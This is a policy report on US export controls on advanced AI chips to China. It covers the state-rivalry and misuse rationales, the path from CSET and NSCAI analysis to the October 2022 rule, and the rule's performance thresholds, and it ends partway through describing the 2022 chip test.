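# Cyber and biological threats in US AI policy and the case for controlling chip exports to China

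## Export controls, AI chips and the two security arguments

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which are laws governing what goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who may receive them. The best-known restriction dates from October 2022, and successive administrations have since tightened, loosened and rewritten it. Officials and analysts have defended chip controls on two grounds. The first is rivalry with a foreign state, since advanced chips help China's armed forces. The second is misuse, since AI systems may help people, whoever they are, carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The 2022 rule rested mainly on rivalry with China, and misuse became a stated reason for controls only later. A chip control could serve one purpose well and the other badly, so its effect on each needs to be assessed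 separately.

### AI chips and computing power

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a group of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor material such as silicon. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines AI chips as chips specialised for training or running AI systems. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the Associated Press that there is no completely agreed definition. For legal purposes, the US government defines them by their measured performance.

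AI chips are specialised for the arithmetic that AI models require. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. Most of these calculations do not depend on one another's results, so an AI chip can do great numbers of them at once, whereas a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, works through them largely in sequence. An AI chip also saves transistors by handling numbers at low precision, which AI models tolerate, and speeds up access to memory. CSET's *AI Chips*, published in 2020, estimated that these chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs, and that a thousandfold gain equals 26 years of ordinary improvement in CPUs. Older AI chips can do the same calculations, but they use so much more electricity that CSET estimated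 their overall cost at ten times or more that of the newest chips.

Developers use this computing power, or compute, for training and inference. In training, the chips run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and gradually adjust its weights to improve its outputs. In inference, the trained model answers questions or carries out tasks, and its weights stay fixed.

Training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of ability, takes many thousands of chips. Suppose, in round numbers, that a training run requires 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that one chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but does useful work only 40 per cent of the time. That chip would need 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 800 years. Ten thousand chips, joined by fast links to share the work and exchange results, would finish in about a month.

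Training requires a large amount of compute before the model exists, while inference uses compute every time the model runs, so a company with millions of customers needs huge numbers of chips for inference as well. A government that denies a developer chips therefore limits both the size of the models the developer can train and the number of people or automated agents it can serve. Someone who already has a finished model needs no training compute, and running the model for a single user takes far fewer chips. For example, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies one terabyte, so 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, with a little room left for the working data.

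### How US export control works

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Unlike the laws before it, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The Act covers dual-use items, which have both civilian uses and military or similar ones, and it defines its terms broadly. Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), an "item" may be a commodity, software or technology, and an export includes any shipment or transmission out of the country, so sending a file abroad can be an export.

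The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Their central part is the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed good, software program or technology a classification number and a reason for control. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends not only on the item but also on its destination, end use and end user, as BIS (2024) set out in guidance to industry. The regulations cover nearly all US-origin goods to some degree, and BIS can refuse a licence even for an unlisted item if, for instance, the buyer is known to take part in weapons proliferation.

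When an exporter applies for a licence, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application alongside Commerce. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a disagreement can go through three levels of committee to the President. Officials may review applications case by case, weighing each sale on its facts, or apply a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant gives them strong reason to approve. For example, they presume denial when an item controlled for national security would contribute directly and significantly to China's military (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Depending on the review policy, the same licence requirement can amount to a ban or to little more than paperwork, and officials can change the policy without changing the list of controlled goods.

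BIS has other tools for cases where a list of controlled goods works poorly. One is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people whose activities are, or might be, contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) calls this an actor-based approach, in contrast to controls on a technology or a whole country. Its weakness is that companies BIS has not named, including affiliates of named companies, may go on buying.

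The foreign direct product rule deals with goods made outside the United States, including many advanced chips that American firms design and factories in Taiwan or South Korea make. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to US regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is such a product. BIS has written several versions of the rule for different goods and buyers, including one for advanced computing. Exporters also need a licence to sell advanced computing items to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of the listed countries, wherever the company itself is located, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

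Export controls also apply to knowledge shared inside the United States. Under BIS's *Export* (2016), an American organisation that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Permanent US residents are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, and the usual applicants for deemed export licences are universities, research institutions and technology firms. In 2019 BIS reviewed only 1,320 deemed export applications, about 4 per cent of its total, and Chinese nationals accounted for about 44 per cent of them.

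An is-informed letter is the quickest of these instruments. BIS writes to tell one company that certain sales now need a licence. The letter is binding on that company, with the same administrative and criminal penalties as a published regulation, but not on competitors that have received no letter. According to the law firm Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024), a letter may prescribe anything from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. BIS can use one for goods it has never controlled before, and sometimes does so while it is still preparing a general rule, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) describes.

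All these powers share a limit that Congress wrote into the Act. Controls that one country imposes alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers offer the same item widely, a problem lawyers call foreign availability. A control that fails for this reason costs American firms sales and leaves the buyer no worse off.

### The state-rivalry argument and the misuse argument

The Act gives both security arguments a legal basis. It permits controls on items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of US security. It also directs the government to control items for use in the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons, and for use in terrorism or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike the first provision, which concerns the strength of states, the second covers harmful acts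 that a state, a criminal group or a lone individual might commit.

Those who make the state-rivalry argument fear that a government, chiefly China's, and the armed forces and companies that serve it will shift the balance of power. BIS described this harm in the 2022 rule, which an *American Journal of International Law* note, *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), quotes at length. BIS wrote that with advanced computing, China could speed up its military planning and logistics, build autonomous military systems, improve its calculations for nuclear weapons and watch its citizens more closely. On this view, selling only to civilian firms offers little reassurance, because China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to make commercial advances serve the armed forces too.

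Export controls achieve something if they leave China with fewer and worse chips than the United States, or delay its access to good ones, even though Chinese firms go on training models. Critics' strongest objection is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry and deprive American firms of revenue, so the gap may eventually narrow. The Congressional Research Service reports this objection and notes that self-reliance was already Chinese policy. The dispute is therefore over how much the controls speed up China's progress, and whether that outweighs what they deny it in the meantime.

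The misuse argument concerns anyone who would use AI to do serious harm, including extortion gangs, terrorist cells and individuals with a grievance as well as hostile states. The expected harm is an event, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital network or the release of a dangerous pathogen. On this view, a control succeeds if such people cannot get significant help from AI. An American lead over China does not ensure this, because even if the best US model is far ahead of every rival, an attacker could still get hold of a weaker one that can guide them through the hard parts of the work.

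Whether an AI system's help is significant depends on its uplift, the added chance of success, or added speed, that it gives someone over what they could do with other tools. If a person would succeed with probability *p* using textbooks, search engines and existing software, and with probability *q* when the AI system is added, the uplift is *q* − *p*. A model that recites a published laboratory method may look alarming but provide almost no uplift, because a quick search would have found the method. The baseline also changes. Once anyone can download a capable model for free, a second model of equal ability adds little for those who have the first, much as foreign availability weakens a control on goods.

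The risk depends on how many people receive uplift as well as how much each one gains. On average, one more attack succeeds if ten expert teams each become ten percentage points more likely to succeed, or if a thousand amateurs each become a tenth of a percentage point more likely to. AI may also lead people to attempt attacks they would otherwise never have begun.

The term "proliferation", borrowed from nuclear weapons policy, means the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. The comparison with nuclear weapons holds for production, since both bombs and frontier AI models require large, costly facilities whose equipment a supplier can try to withhold. A state building a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is made in plants that inspectors and satellites have some chance of finding. A developer of frontier models needs data centres full of chips that only a handful of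 firms can make.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for copying. A second bomb needs as much fissile material as the first, but model weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost. The trillion-weight model above would fit on a one-terabyte drive. A company that keeps its weights private and lets customers use the model over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off accounts. Once it publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, it cannot recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Theft has much the same effect if the thief passes the file on. Chips still limit how many copies someone can run at once, but that limit may not constrain a small group.

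The two arguments often support the same policy. Suppose a Chinese military research institute wants to train a model that finds unknown flaws in the software of American power stations. If it cannot get equivalent chips elsewhere, withholding American chips would both weaken a rival's military and keep a tool for attacking critical infrastructure from an organization that would use it.

Suppose instead that a Chinese company trains a model about a year behind the best American ones and publishes the weights, and a criminal group in a third country uses it to write extortion software. Little has gone wrong according to the state-rivalry argument, because the group does not work for Beijing, and the year's lag might even be evidence that the controls are working. Under the misuse argument, the controls have failed, or at best have given defenders a year to repair their systems. They could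 have stopped the group only by preventing the company from training such a capable model. Even then, the criminals might have downloaded a similar model from an American company, which limits on chip sales to China would not have prevented.

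## Why analysts and officials chose chips as the thing to control, 2019–2022

The argument for controlling chips took shape at CSET in 2020, more than two years before the October 2022 rule. The centre had opened in January 2019 to "prepare a generation of policymakers, analysts, and diplomats" for new technologies (Daniels and Chang, *National Power After AI*, 2021). *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (2020), by CSET researcher Buchanan, summed up machine learning in one sentence, as systems that use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. It offered this "triad" as a framework for national security decisions. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI has to deny it at least one of these three inputs.

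### From three ingredients to one

Data and algorithms are hard to deny to anyone. Researchers publish their algorithms, programmers share code as files, and a leaked dataset can be copied widely within hours. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann concluded in CSET's *AI Chips* that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for controls, which leaves the hardware. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created to advise it and the President, agreed about algorithms a year later. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) said that controls on them would probably fail because so many people already have them and use them commercially.

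This argument rules out two of the three targets but doesn't establish that chips are a good one. Its proponents also had to show that advanced chips greatly affect what a country can do with AI, and that China could neither make them nor buy them elsewhere.

In *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan (2020) explained the importance of advanced chips in terms of cost. He counted a chip as state-of-the-art if its transistors measured 16 nanometres or less, and estimated that up-to-date manufacture and AI-specific design together made a chip 100 to 10,000 times as cost-effective as an old general-purpose one. By his figures, training the leading systems of Google's DeepMind already cost $5 million to $100 million, so a developer limited to old or unspecialised chips would soon be unable to afford the work.

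This argument is weaker for smaller computing jobs. If older chips multiply costs by ten, a $100 million training run becomes a $1 billion one, which very few organisations could pay for, but a $10,000 job becomes a $100,000 one, which a government laboratory or a successful extortion gang could still afford. Khan was writing about national competitiveness at the frontier, where the added cost is ruinous. He mentioned cybersecurity as one of the applications that would need a great deal of computation, but the harm he warned of was the loss of an American and allied advantage.

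### The chokepoints in the supply chain

A chokepoint is a stage of production where one or a few suppliers control something every producer needs. Chip production has several. American firms dominate the specialised software used to design advanced chips. Khan found that firms from the United States, Taiwan and South Korea controlled essentially all the factories, known as fabs, that could make state-of-the-art chips. The fabs depend on machines from American, Dutch and Japanese companies.

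The hardest of these machines to replace are for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. According to NSCAI, only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography could mass-produce chips of the 5-nanometre generation, and the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92 per cent of the most advanced American-designed chips.

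Chinese AI chip designers depended on this chain at nearly every step. Khan and Mann noted that the designers used American software and sent their designs abroad for manufacture, although one Chinese firm had recently gained a small amount of advanced manufacturing capacity. By Khan's count, only 8.5 per cent of the world's chip factory capacity could make state-of-the-art AI chips, so a control aimed at those factories could, in principle, leave the rest of the trade alone.

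A government could use the chokepoints in two ways. It could withhold finished chips, which would immediately reduce the computing power a rival could buy but give the rival's own chipmakers a captive market. Or it could withhold the machines for making chips, which would have little effect on current supply but slow the building of a domestic replacement. Khan's boldest forecast was that China might be unable to make such chips for ten years or more if the allies acted together to limit its access to chipmaking technology.

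In the same period, CSET argued that it was in the interest of the United States and other democracies for China to keep relying on them for the best chips. That would require continued sales, so this version of the proposal, taken literally, meant supplying China with chips while denying it the means to make its own. The October 2022 rule instead restricted both chips and the means to make them.

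The United States did not control every chokepoint. In 2019 the Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from delivering an EUV machine to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, and the contract expired before delivery. The Netherlands did not say what it would do about future sales. NSCAI found that many allies had no legal power to impose export controls unilaterally and left such decisions to multilateral bodies. The main one, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 42 members, including Russia, and made decisions by consensus.

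### Three properties of computing power

Later writers made a more general case for controlling compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of the technical options, summarises it as three properties of compute that data, algorithms and trained models lack. Compute is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell a chip. It is quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and the operations they perform. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. Each property holds only up to a point, and these limits affect what a control can do.

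Export controls are better at stopping a company from owning chips than from using them, because a company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one in somebody else's data centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* observed that even the new US rules placed no controls on Chinese AI firms' use of cloud providers, inside or outside China, to train models.

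Counting chips works well at the point of sale, when the exporter's records show how many of each type went to which buyer, but badly afterwards. The buyer can resell the chips, move them to another country or let a military laboratory use them, and the chips have no mechanism for reporting this to the US government. Ansari points out that the export controls assume officials can verify end use after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but don't give them the means to do either.

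The count of operations is also an imperfect proxy for the model abilities that worry people. If a better training method achieves the same result with a quarter of the operations, a developer who once needed 10,000 chips needs only 2,500, and a limit that used to constrain that developer no longer does. Ansari lists such efficiency gains among the main threats to any policy based on compute.

A very large data centre is hard to hide, but a smaller one may be easy to mistake for something else. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures Ansari cites. That averages 150 kilowatts, which is modest for an industrial site. Power use alone also cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. In cooperative data centres, software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has identified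 AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

A finished model has none of the three properties, since its weights can be copied like any other file. The NSCAI commissioners warned that theft of a trained model "essentially provides malicious actors access to a final product", and they recommended better cybersecurity at research institutions.

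### What the 2021 commission recommended

Congress had asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for ways to advance AI to meet the country's "national security and defense needs", according to *The Final Report* (2021). The commission's advice on exports was more cautious than the policy that followed.

The commissioners warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" would probably do substantial damage to the American chip industry and might make the country less competitive overall. They wanted controls on chipmaking equipment first, and recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all adopt a presumption of denial for sales to China of EUV machines and the most capable machines of the previous type, argon fluoride immersion. According to NSCAI's *Technology Protection*,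 the purpose was partly to slow the growth of rivals' own industries in sensitive technologies with defence uses. The commissioners also set a measurable goal of staying two generations ahead of China in designing and making chips.

For AI chips themselves, they proposed much lighter controls. An American firm selling very high-end chips to China would have to certify that the buyer would not use them for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and would send BIS a quarterly list of sales, quantities and customers. They wrote that controls based on end use "will not be effective at preventing technology transfer to determined adversaries", but might deter American firms from knowingly taking part in abuses. The recommendation appeared under a heading about preventing the "malicious use" of AI, by which they meant governments watching their own citizens rather than hacking or bioweapons.

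The commission did take AI-enabled cyber and biological threats seriously, but in a different part of its work. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* describes malware that could change form thousands of times inside a network, and machine learning tools that could already find vulnerabilities and choose targets. The commissioners also wrote that AI might allow someone to engineer a pathogen for lethality or to target a particular genetic profile. They attributed the wider danger to "state and non-state adversaries", not to China alone.

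They recommended defensive measures against these threats. For cyberattacks, they asked for AI systems that detect intrusions and a joint centre to plan and coordinate cyber operations. For biological threats, they asked the government to raise the profile of biosecurity, widen the National Biodefense Strategy and warn people about foreign collection of genetic data, especially by the Chinese company BGI. They justified export controls on grounds of military advantage and human rights. Their recommendations did not connect chip controls with AI-assisted attacks, a connection the later misuse argument made.

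The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) later also included export controls on critical AI hardware among the measures that may slow the spread of offensive cyber capabilities, but said such measures are unlikely to last.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic chips, which process information, and memory chips, which store it. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) recalled that the country had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but said "that is not the strategic environment we are in today".

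The two goals lead to different controls. If American firms have reached generation 10 of chips and the goal is a two-generation lead, officials can permit sales of anything up to generation 8, then permit generation 9 when American firms reach generation 11. If the goal is the largest possible lead, selling generation 7 or 8 chips works against it whenever those chips are better than what China would otherwise have, and American progress is no reason to loosen the controls. Officials can still limit the controls, because each refusal costs American firms revenue and strains relations with allies, but the goal itself doesn't set that limit.

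The commission had drafted an executive order for the President under which a control needed a clear strategic objective, a focus on chokepoints and coordination with allies that make the same technology. Officials would also have to estimate how long competitors would need to build a substitute, and at what cost. Officials can check results against the objective of a fixed lead, but it is much harder to tell when a policy of maximum lead has achieved enough.

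Sullivan and his colleagues nevertheless described their approach as narrow. CEPA's *Export Controls*, a study of transatlantic policy, sets his new goal beside the administration's slogan of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a short list of technologies. The goal and the slogan are compatible if "small" refers to the number of technologies on the list. In the speech, Sullivan said that most of the country's success would depend on a few technologies. But he chose computing, biotechnology and clean energy because they are "force multipliers" that affect everything else. A control that covers only advanced chips can still affect hospitals, car makers and universities, because they use the same hardware as weapons designers.

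He also gave export controls a more aggressive purpose. He said allied restrictions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. In his view, this showed that controls, which officials had once seen mainly as a preventative tool, could be a "new strategic asset" that imposes costs on adversaries and degrades their forces over time.

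His argument was about rivalry between states, and the threat he named was a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". AI-enabled cyber or biological misuse was not among his reasons. He described biotechnology as a source of medicines, materials and industrial strength, and cybersecurity as a way to protect American inventions from theft.

### Who shaped the policy

Some of the people connected with the 2020 papers were by then in government. Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, and in *Ben Buchanan on AI*, a late 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, he recalled arriving with hypotheses about AI that he already believed to be sound. CSET listed Tarun Chhabra as a co-author of a February 2020 paper about working with allies on AI. On 30 September 2022, a week before the rule came out, he spoke as the National Security Council's senior director for technology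 and national security at a public Brookings event, *US-China Relations Through the Lens of Technology Competition* (2022).

Sullivan spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation with ties to the commission. Schmidt chairs it, and its *Economy Interim Panel Report* (2022) lists Robert Work, his vice chair on the commission, as a member of the board of advisers. Sullivan had addressed the commission itself the year before.

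One fair criticism is that a small circle produced the analysis, advised Congress, provided the platform for the announcement and supplied officials to the White House that adopted the policy, and that a technology executive with no elected office led two of the bodies involved. Agreement within such a circle is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, the commission cited Khan's supply-chain work in its notes on the abilities of lithography machines and on the other equipment that allies might restrict, so its support for the chokepoint argument was not independent of his.

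In the circle's defence, the government had little expertise of its own for working out which machines mattered. The 2018 Act required the Commerce Department to identify emerging and foundational technologies that needed control, but NSCAI reported that by March 2021 it had not named one. A Commerce committee of about twenty outside technical experts on emerging technology did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020. The circle was also bipartisan. The Special Competitive Studies Project's advisers included Michèle Flournoy, who served in the Obama administration, and Matt Pottinger, who served in Trump's.

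The texts suggest that outside analysts strongly influenced the focus on hardware and chokepoints, which appears first in the CSET papers, then in the commission's work and then in the administration's policy. Outside influence seems weaker on the administration's goal of a maximum lead, since the commission had recommended a lead of two generations and warned against broad chip controls. Three organisations worried about catastrophic risks from AI, GCRI, FLI and CHAI, also sent the commission their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), but the commission still based its case for chip controls on rivalry and human rights.

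### Whether talk of a race helped to start one

Critics of the policy also object to the idea of a race. If American officials say they are in a race with China and act accordingly, Chinese officials have reason to speed up, which American officials can then cite as proof that they were right. Seeking the largest possible lead makes this worse, because it implies that no level of Chinese progress is acceptable, which leaves Beijing little to gain from restraint.

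The objection covers acceleration in both the use of AI and the making of chips. On use, CSET, which did the most to develop the chip argument, raised one of the main worries about racing. Its paper with the Bipartisan Policy Center warned that competition could push governments to deploy "untested and poorly understood systems", leading to accidents and unintended escalation. In a short 2020 film from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, Paul Scharre proposed that the United States and its allies build international norms for safe and reliable military AI.

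CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that American restrictions gave China's chip industry a push it had lacked and "turbocharged" its efforts to do without American equipment. A Chinese chipmaker that fears losing its American supplier starts to buy from Chinese or other foreign toolmakers, even where the American machine is better. The American firm loses revenue that would have paid for research, and its competitors gain customers to learn from. Chinese commentators also criticized the restrictions on political grounds. Lamb (2022), writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, attributed the American strategy to a "Cold War mentality".

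Defenders of the controls reply that China's drive for self-sufficiency came first. A report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that China's 2017 national AI strategy already stressed developing AI chips at home. Axios' *The new arms race over AI-specific chips* (2018) reported that Baidu had just announced its own AI processor, although the arms race in the headline was among technology companies. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* likewise argues that China wanted to end its dependence on foreign suppliers of chipmaking equipment long before the wider American controls.

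These dates show that American policy did not create the ambition for self-sufficiency, but they don't show how much it added to the effort. A government can want self-sufficiency for years while its companies keep buying better foreign products, and the restrictions were most likely to change the companies' choices. The years just before 2022 are a poor baseline for measuring that change because American pressure had already begun. *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips* (Ernst, 2020), based on fieldwork in China in 2019, described an industry already facing "unprecedented" US restrictions on technology exports.

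Sullivan has since defended the approach, arguing that rivalry can be managed. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the administration's plan was to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict, and he thought its record showed that this was possible. That record is evidence against the fear of early escalation. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, since two governments can avoid a crisis while each builds as fast as it can.

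## The October 2022 chip rule and its 2023 revision

BIS first cut off China's supply of the leading AI chips through "is-informed" letters to Nvidia and AMD. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell its A100 chip, the forthcoming H100 or anything similar to China or Russia. AMD, a smaller American rival, received a similar letter covering its MI250. Nvidia told investors that officials were worried the chips could be used for, or diverted to, military purposes in the two countries.

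The general rule followed on 7 October. A press release issued that day by the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists recent "company-specific restrictions" among the steps that led to the rule but names neither company. The equipment controls took effect immediately, the limits on Americans' work in Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and the chip controls on 21 October.

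BIS did not ask for public comment before issuing the rule. The 2018 Act's procedure for controlling emerging technologies includes a comment period, but BIS chose not to use that procedure, citing the urgent need to counter China's actions. When companies complained about the speed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

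### What BIS controlled

The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added two entries to the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers chips above a set performance level, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, so a seller cannot avoid the control by mounting the chip in a server. Exporters need a licence to send either to China, and officials review most applications under a presumption of denial. The bureau expected about 1,700 more licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for chips, computers and the related software and technology. It exempted deemed exports, so the new requirement did not stop a Chinese engineer at an American chip company from working with the technology.

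A second control depends on what the buyer is building. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion double-precision calculations a second, or 200 quadrillion at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of racks six and a half feet high covering 6,400 square feet of floor. An exporter who knows that a chip will go into such a machine in China needs a licence even if the chip is too weak to fall under 3A090. The control is weak because it depends on what the exporter knows. One commenter told BIS that a Chinese operator could buy a machine below the limit and quietly upgrade it later with parts from other suppliers.

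To control chips made abroad, including in Taiwan, BIS wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputer parts, and extended another to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. A Taiwanese factory that relies on American equipment now needs a US licence to ship a 3A090 chip to China, even if no American company takes part in the sale. The chip version also requires a Chinese company that designs an advanced AI chip with American software to get a licence before sending the design to a foreign factory. BIS justified this by pointing to earlier Chinese-designed chips that ended up supporting China's military.

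BIS also restricted the work of "US persons", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies. Without a licence, they may not support chip production at a Chinese factory that makes any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of that generation;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
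- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Support includes shipping a machine, arranging the shipment or servicing it, even if the machine has no American content. An American engineer who maintained Japanese equipment in such a factory had to stop or get a licence. One commenter objected that engineers could give up their citizenship, take a third country's passport and carry on. BIS answered that it had no power over immigration, but warned anyone considering this not to assume they could return to the United States.

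The equipment controls list particular machines, mostly for depositing very thin layers of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. A broader provision covers any item subject to US export regulations if the exporter knows it will help make chips at one of the advanced Chinese factories. BIS said it would presume to deny licenses here too, but would review applications case by case for factories in China whose owners are based in the United States or certain friendly countries. The exception mattered a great deal to Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean companies that make much of their memory in China.

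### Whether this was the first major intervention

The US government had already intervened on AI before the October 2022 rule, though accounts of US policy often treat that rule as its first major intervention. BIS had previously restricted sales to all 28 organisations in the rule. In February 2015 it listed China's National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors to build two supercomputers that officials believed were helping with nuclear weapons work. In June 2019 BIS added Sugon, a maker of high-performance computers, and four related organisations, and in April 2021 it added seven more, including the chip designer Phytium. BIS says it made the 28 listings between 2015 and 2021, but its citations for Northwestern Polytechnical University go back to May 2001.

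The October 2019 listings concerned AI directly. BIS restricted sales to the face recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and to the speech technology company iFlytek, because of their part in the surveillance and repression of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In January 2020 BIS also imposed a narrow licence requirement on software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images.

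The October 2022 rule was the first time BIS had controlled AI chips by their performance for a whole country. Washington had already denied computing hardware to Chinese supercomputer builders and American goods to Chinese AI companies. Before the August letters, a Chinese internet company or university that was not on the Entity List could generally buy A100s without a licence, but after October the buyer's identity hardly mattered. "First major intervention" is a fair description if it refers to that change in method and scale.

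BIS explained the change by citing military-civil fusion, which makes it hard for an exporter to tell a civilian order from a military one. A list of military buyers will therefore miss many military orders.

### The reasons BIS gave in 2022

In the opening part of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described how it believed China was using advanced chips and supercomputers. It listed better planning and logistics, faster and more accurate military decisions, and autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. It also listed calculations for nuclear weapons and for hypersonic and other missiles, analysis of battlefield effects, and surveillance of China's own citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

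These reasons do not include AI-assisted cyberattacks or AI help with biological weapons. BIS did mention electronic warfare, but that means jamming or deceiving an opponent's radars and radio communications rather than hacking. It also mentioned intelligence collection, which often involves breaking into computers, but did not suggest that AI would help with the break-ins.

Biological weapons appear once in the opening part of the rule, in a description of the 2018 Act. The Act requires the government to control Americans' activities related to nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, and BIS needed that authority for its limits on US persons. When BIS applied the authority to chip factories, it gave missile and nuclear programmes as examples. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS reprinted existing list entries, including one that controls technology for developing "intrusion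 software" (tools for breaking into computers) but is not specific to AI.

It is hard to read the misuse argument into the 2022 rule. BIS repeatedly used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", which normally includes biological weapons, but it illustrated the phrase with nuclear weapons and missiles, and the danger it described was a government laboratory running large physics calculations. Nothing in the rule describes a person with little training getting laboratory advice from a chatbot. The most direct reference to disease is a concession. For SenseTime, iFlytek and three other listed AI companies, officials will consider case by case any item needed to detect, identify or treat infectious disease.

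The rule's geographic scope also suggests that it was not meant to stop criminals or terrorists from using AI, since a government with that aim would have had little reason to limit the controls to one country. In October 2022 a buyer in Brazil or Nigeria could order A100s without a licence, provided the chips were not going on to China or another restricted destination. BIS did create a lower tier of chips under the heading "anti-terrorism", but this is an established category in the regulations, and here it required licences for sales to Iran, Syria and North Korea.

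### Whether the controls suited the reasons

The supercomputer control fits the worry about nuclear weapons better than the chip control does. Simulations of explosions and airflow usually need double-precision (64-bit) numbers because small rounding errors build up over many steps. BIS counted double- and single-precision calculations when it defined a supercomputer, but for 3A090 it used a chip's best score at any precision. For an AI chip, that is usually the score at 8 or 16 bits, the precision that AI models use. The chip threshold therefore identifies hardware that is good for AI, and it is best justified by the military and surveillance uses that depend on AI.

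Some of those uses need few advanced chips or none. One commenter wrote that China's military systems mostly rely on older chips made in China, which US controls barely affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that this might be true of some weapons, but said that advanced chips were critical for the most advanced ones, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers that help to design them. This is a reasonable argument for using the controls to limit weapons design and the training of large models, but a much weaker one for using them to weaken the weapons China already has or the face-recognition systems already running in Xinjiang.

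Other commenters warned that the rule would give the market to Chinese suppliers, and one said it had already significantly helped Chinese materials suppliers. BIS said it had aimed at "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make, and promised to adjust the controls if that changed. This is the chokepoint argument from the CSET papers, which weakens as Chinese firms learn to make the items.

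### The 2022 test and the chips built to pass it

Under the original 3A090, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. It had to reach a processing score of 4,800 and be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers:

processing score = trillions of operations per second × bit length

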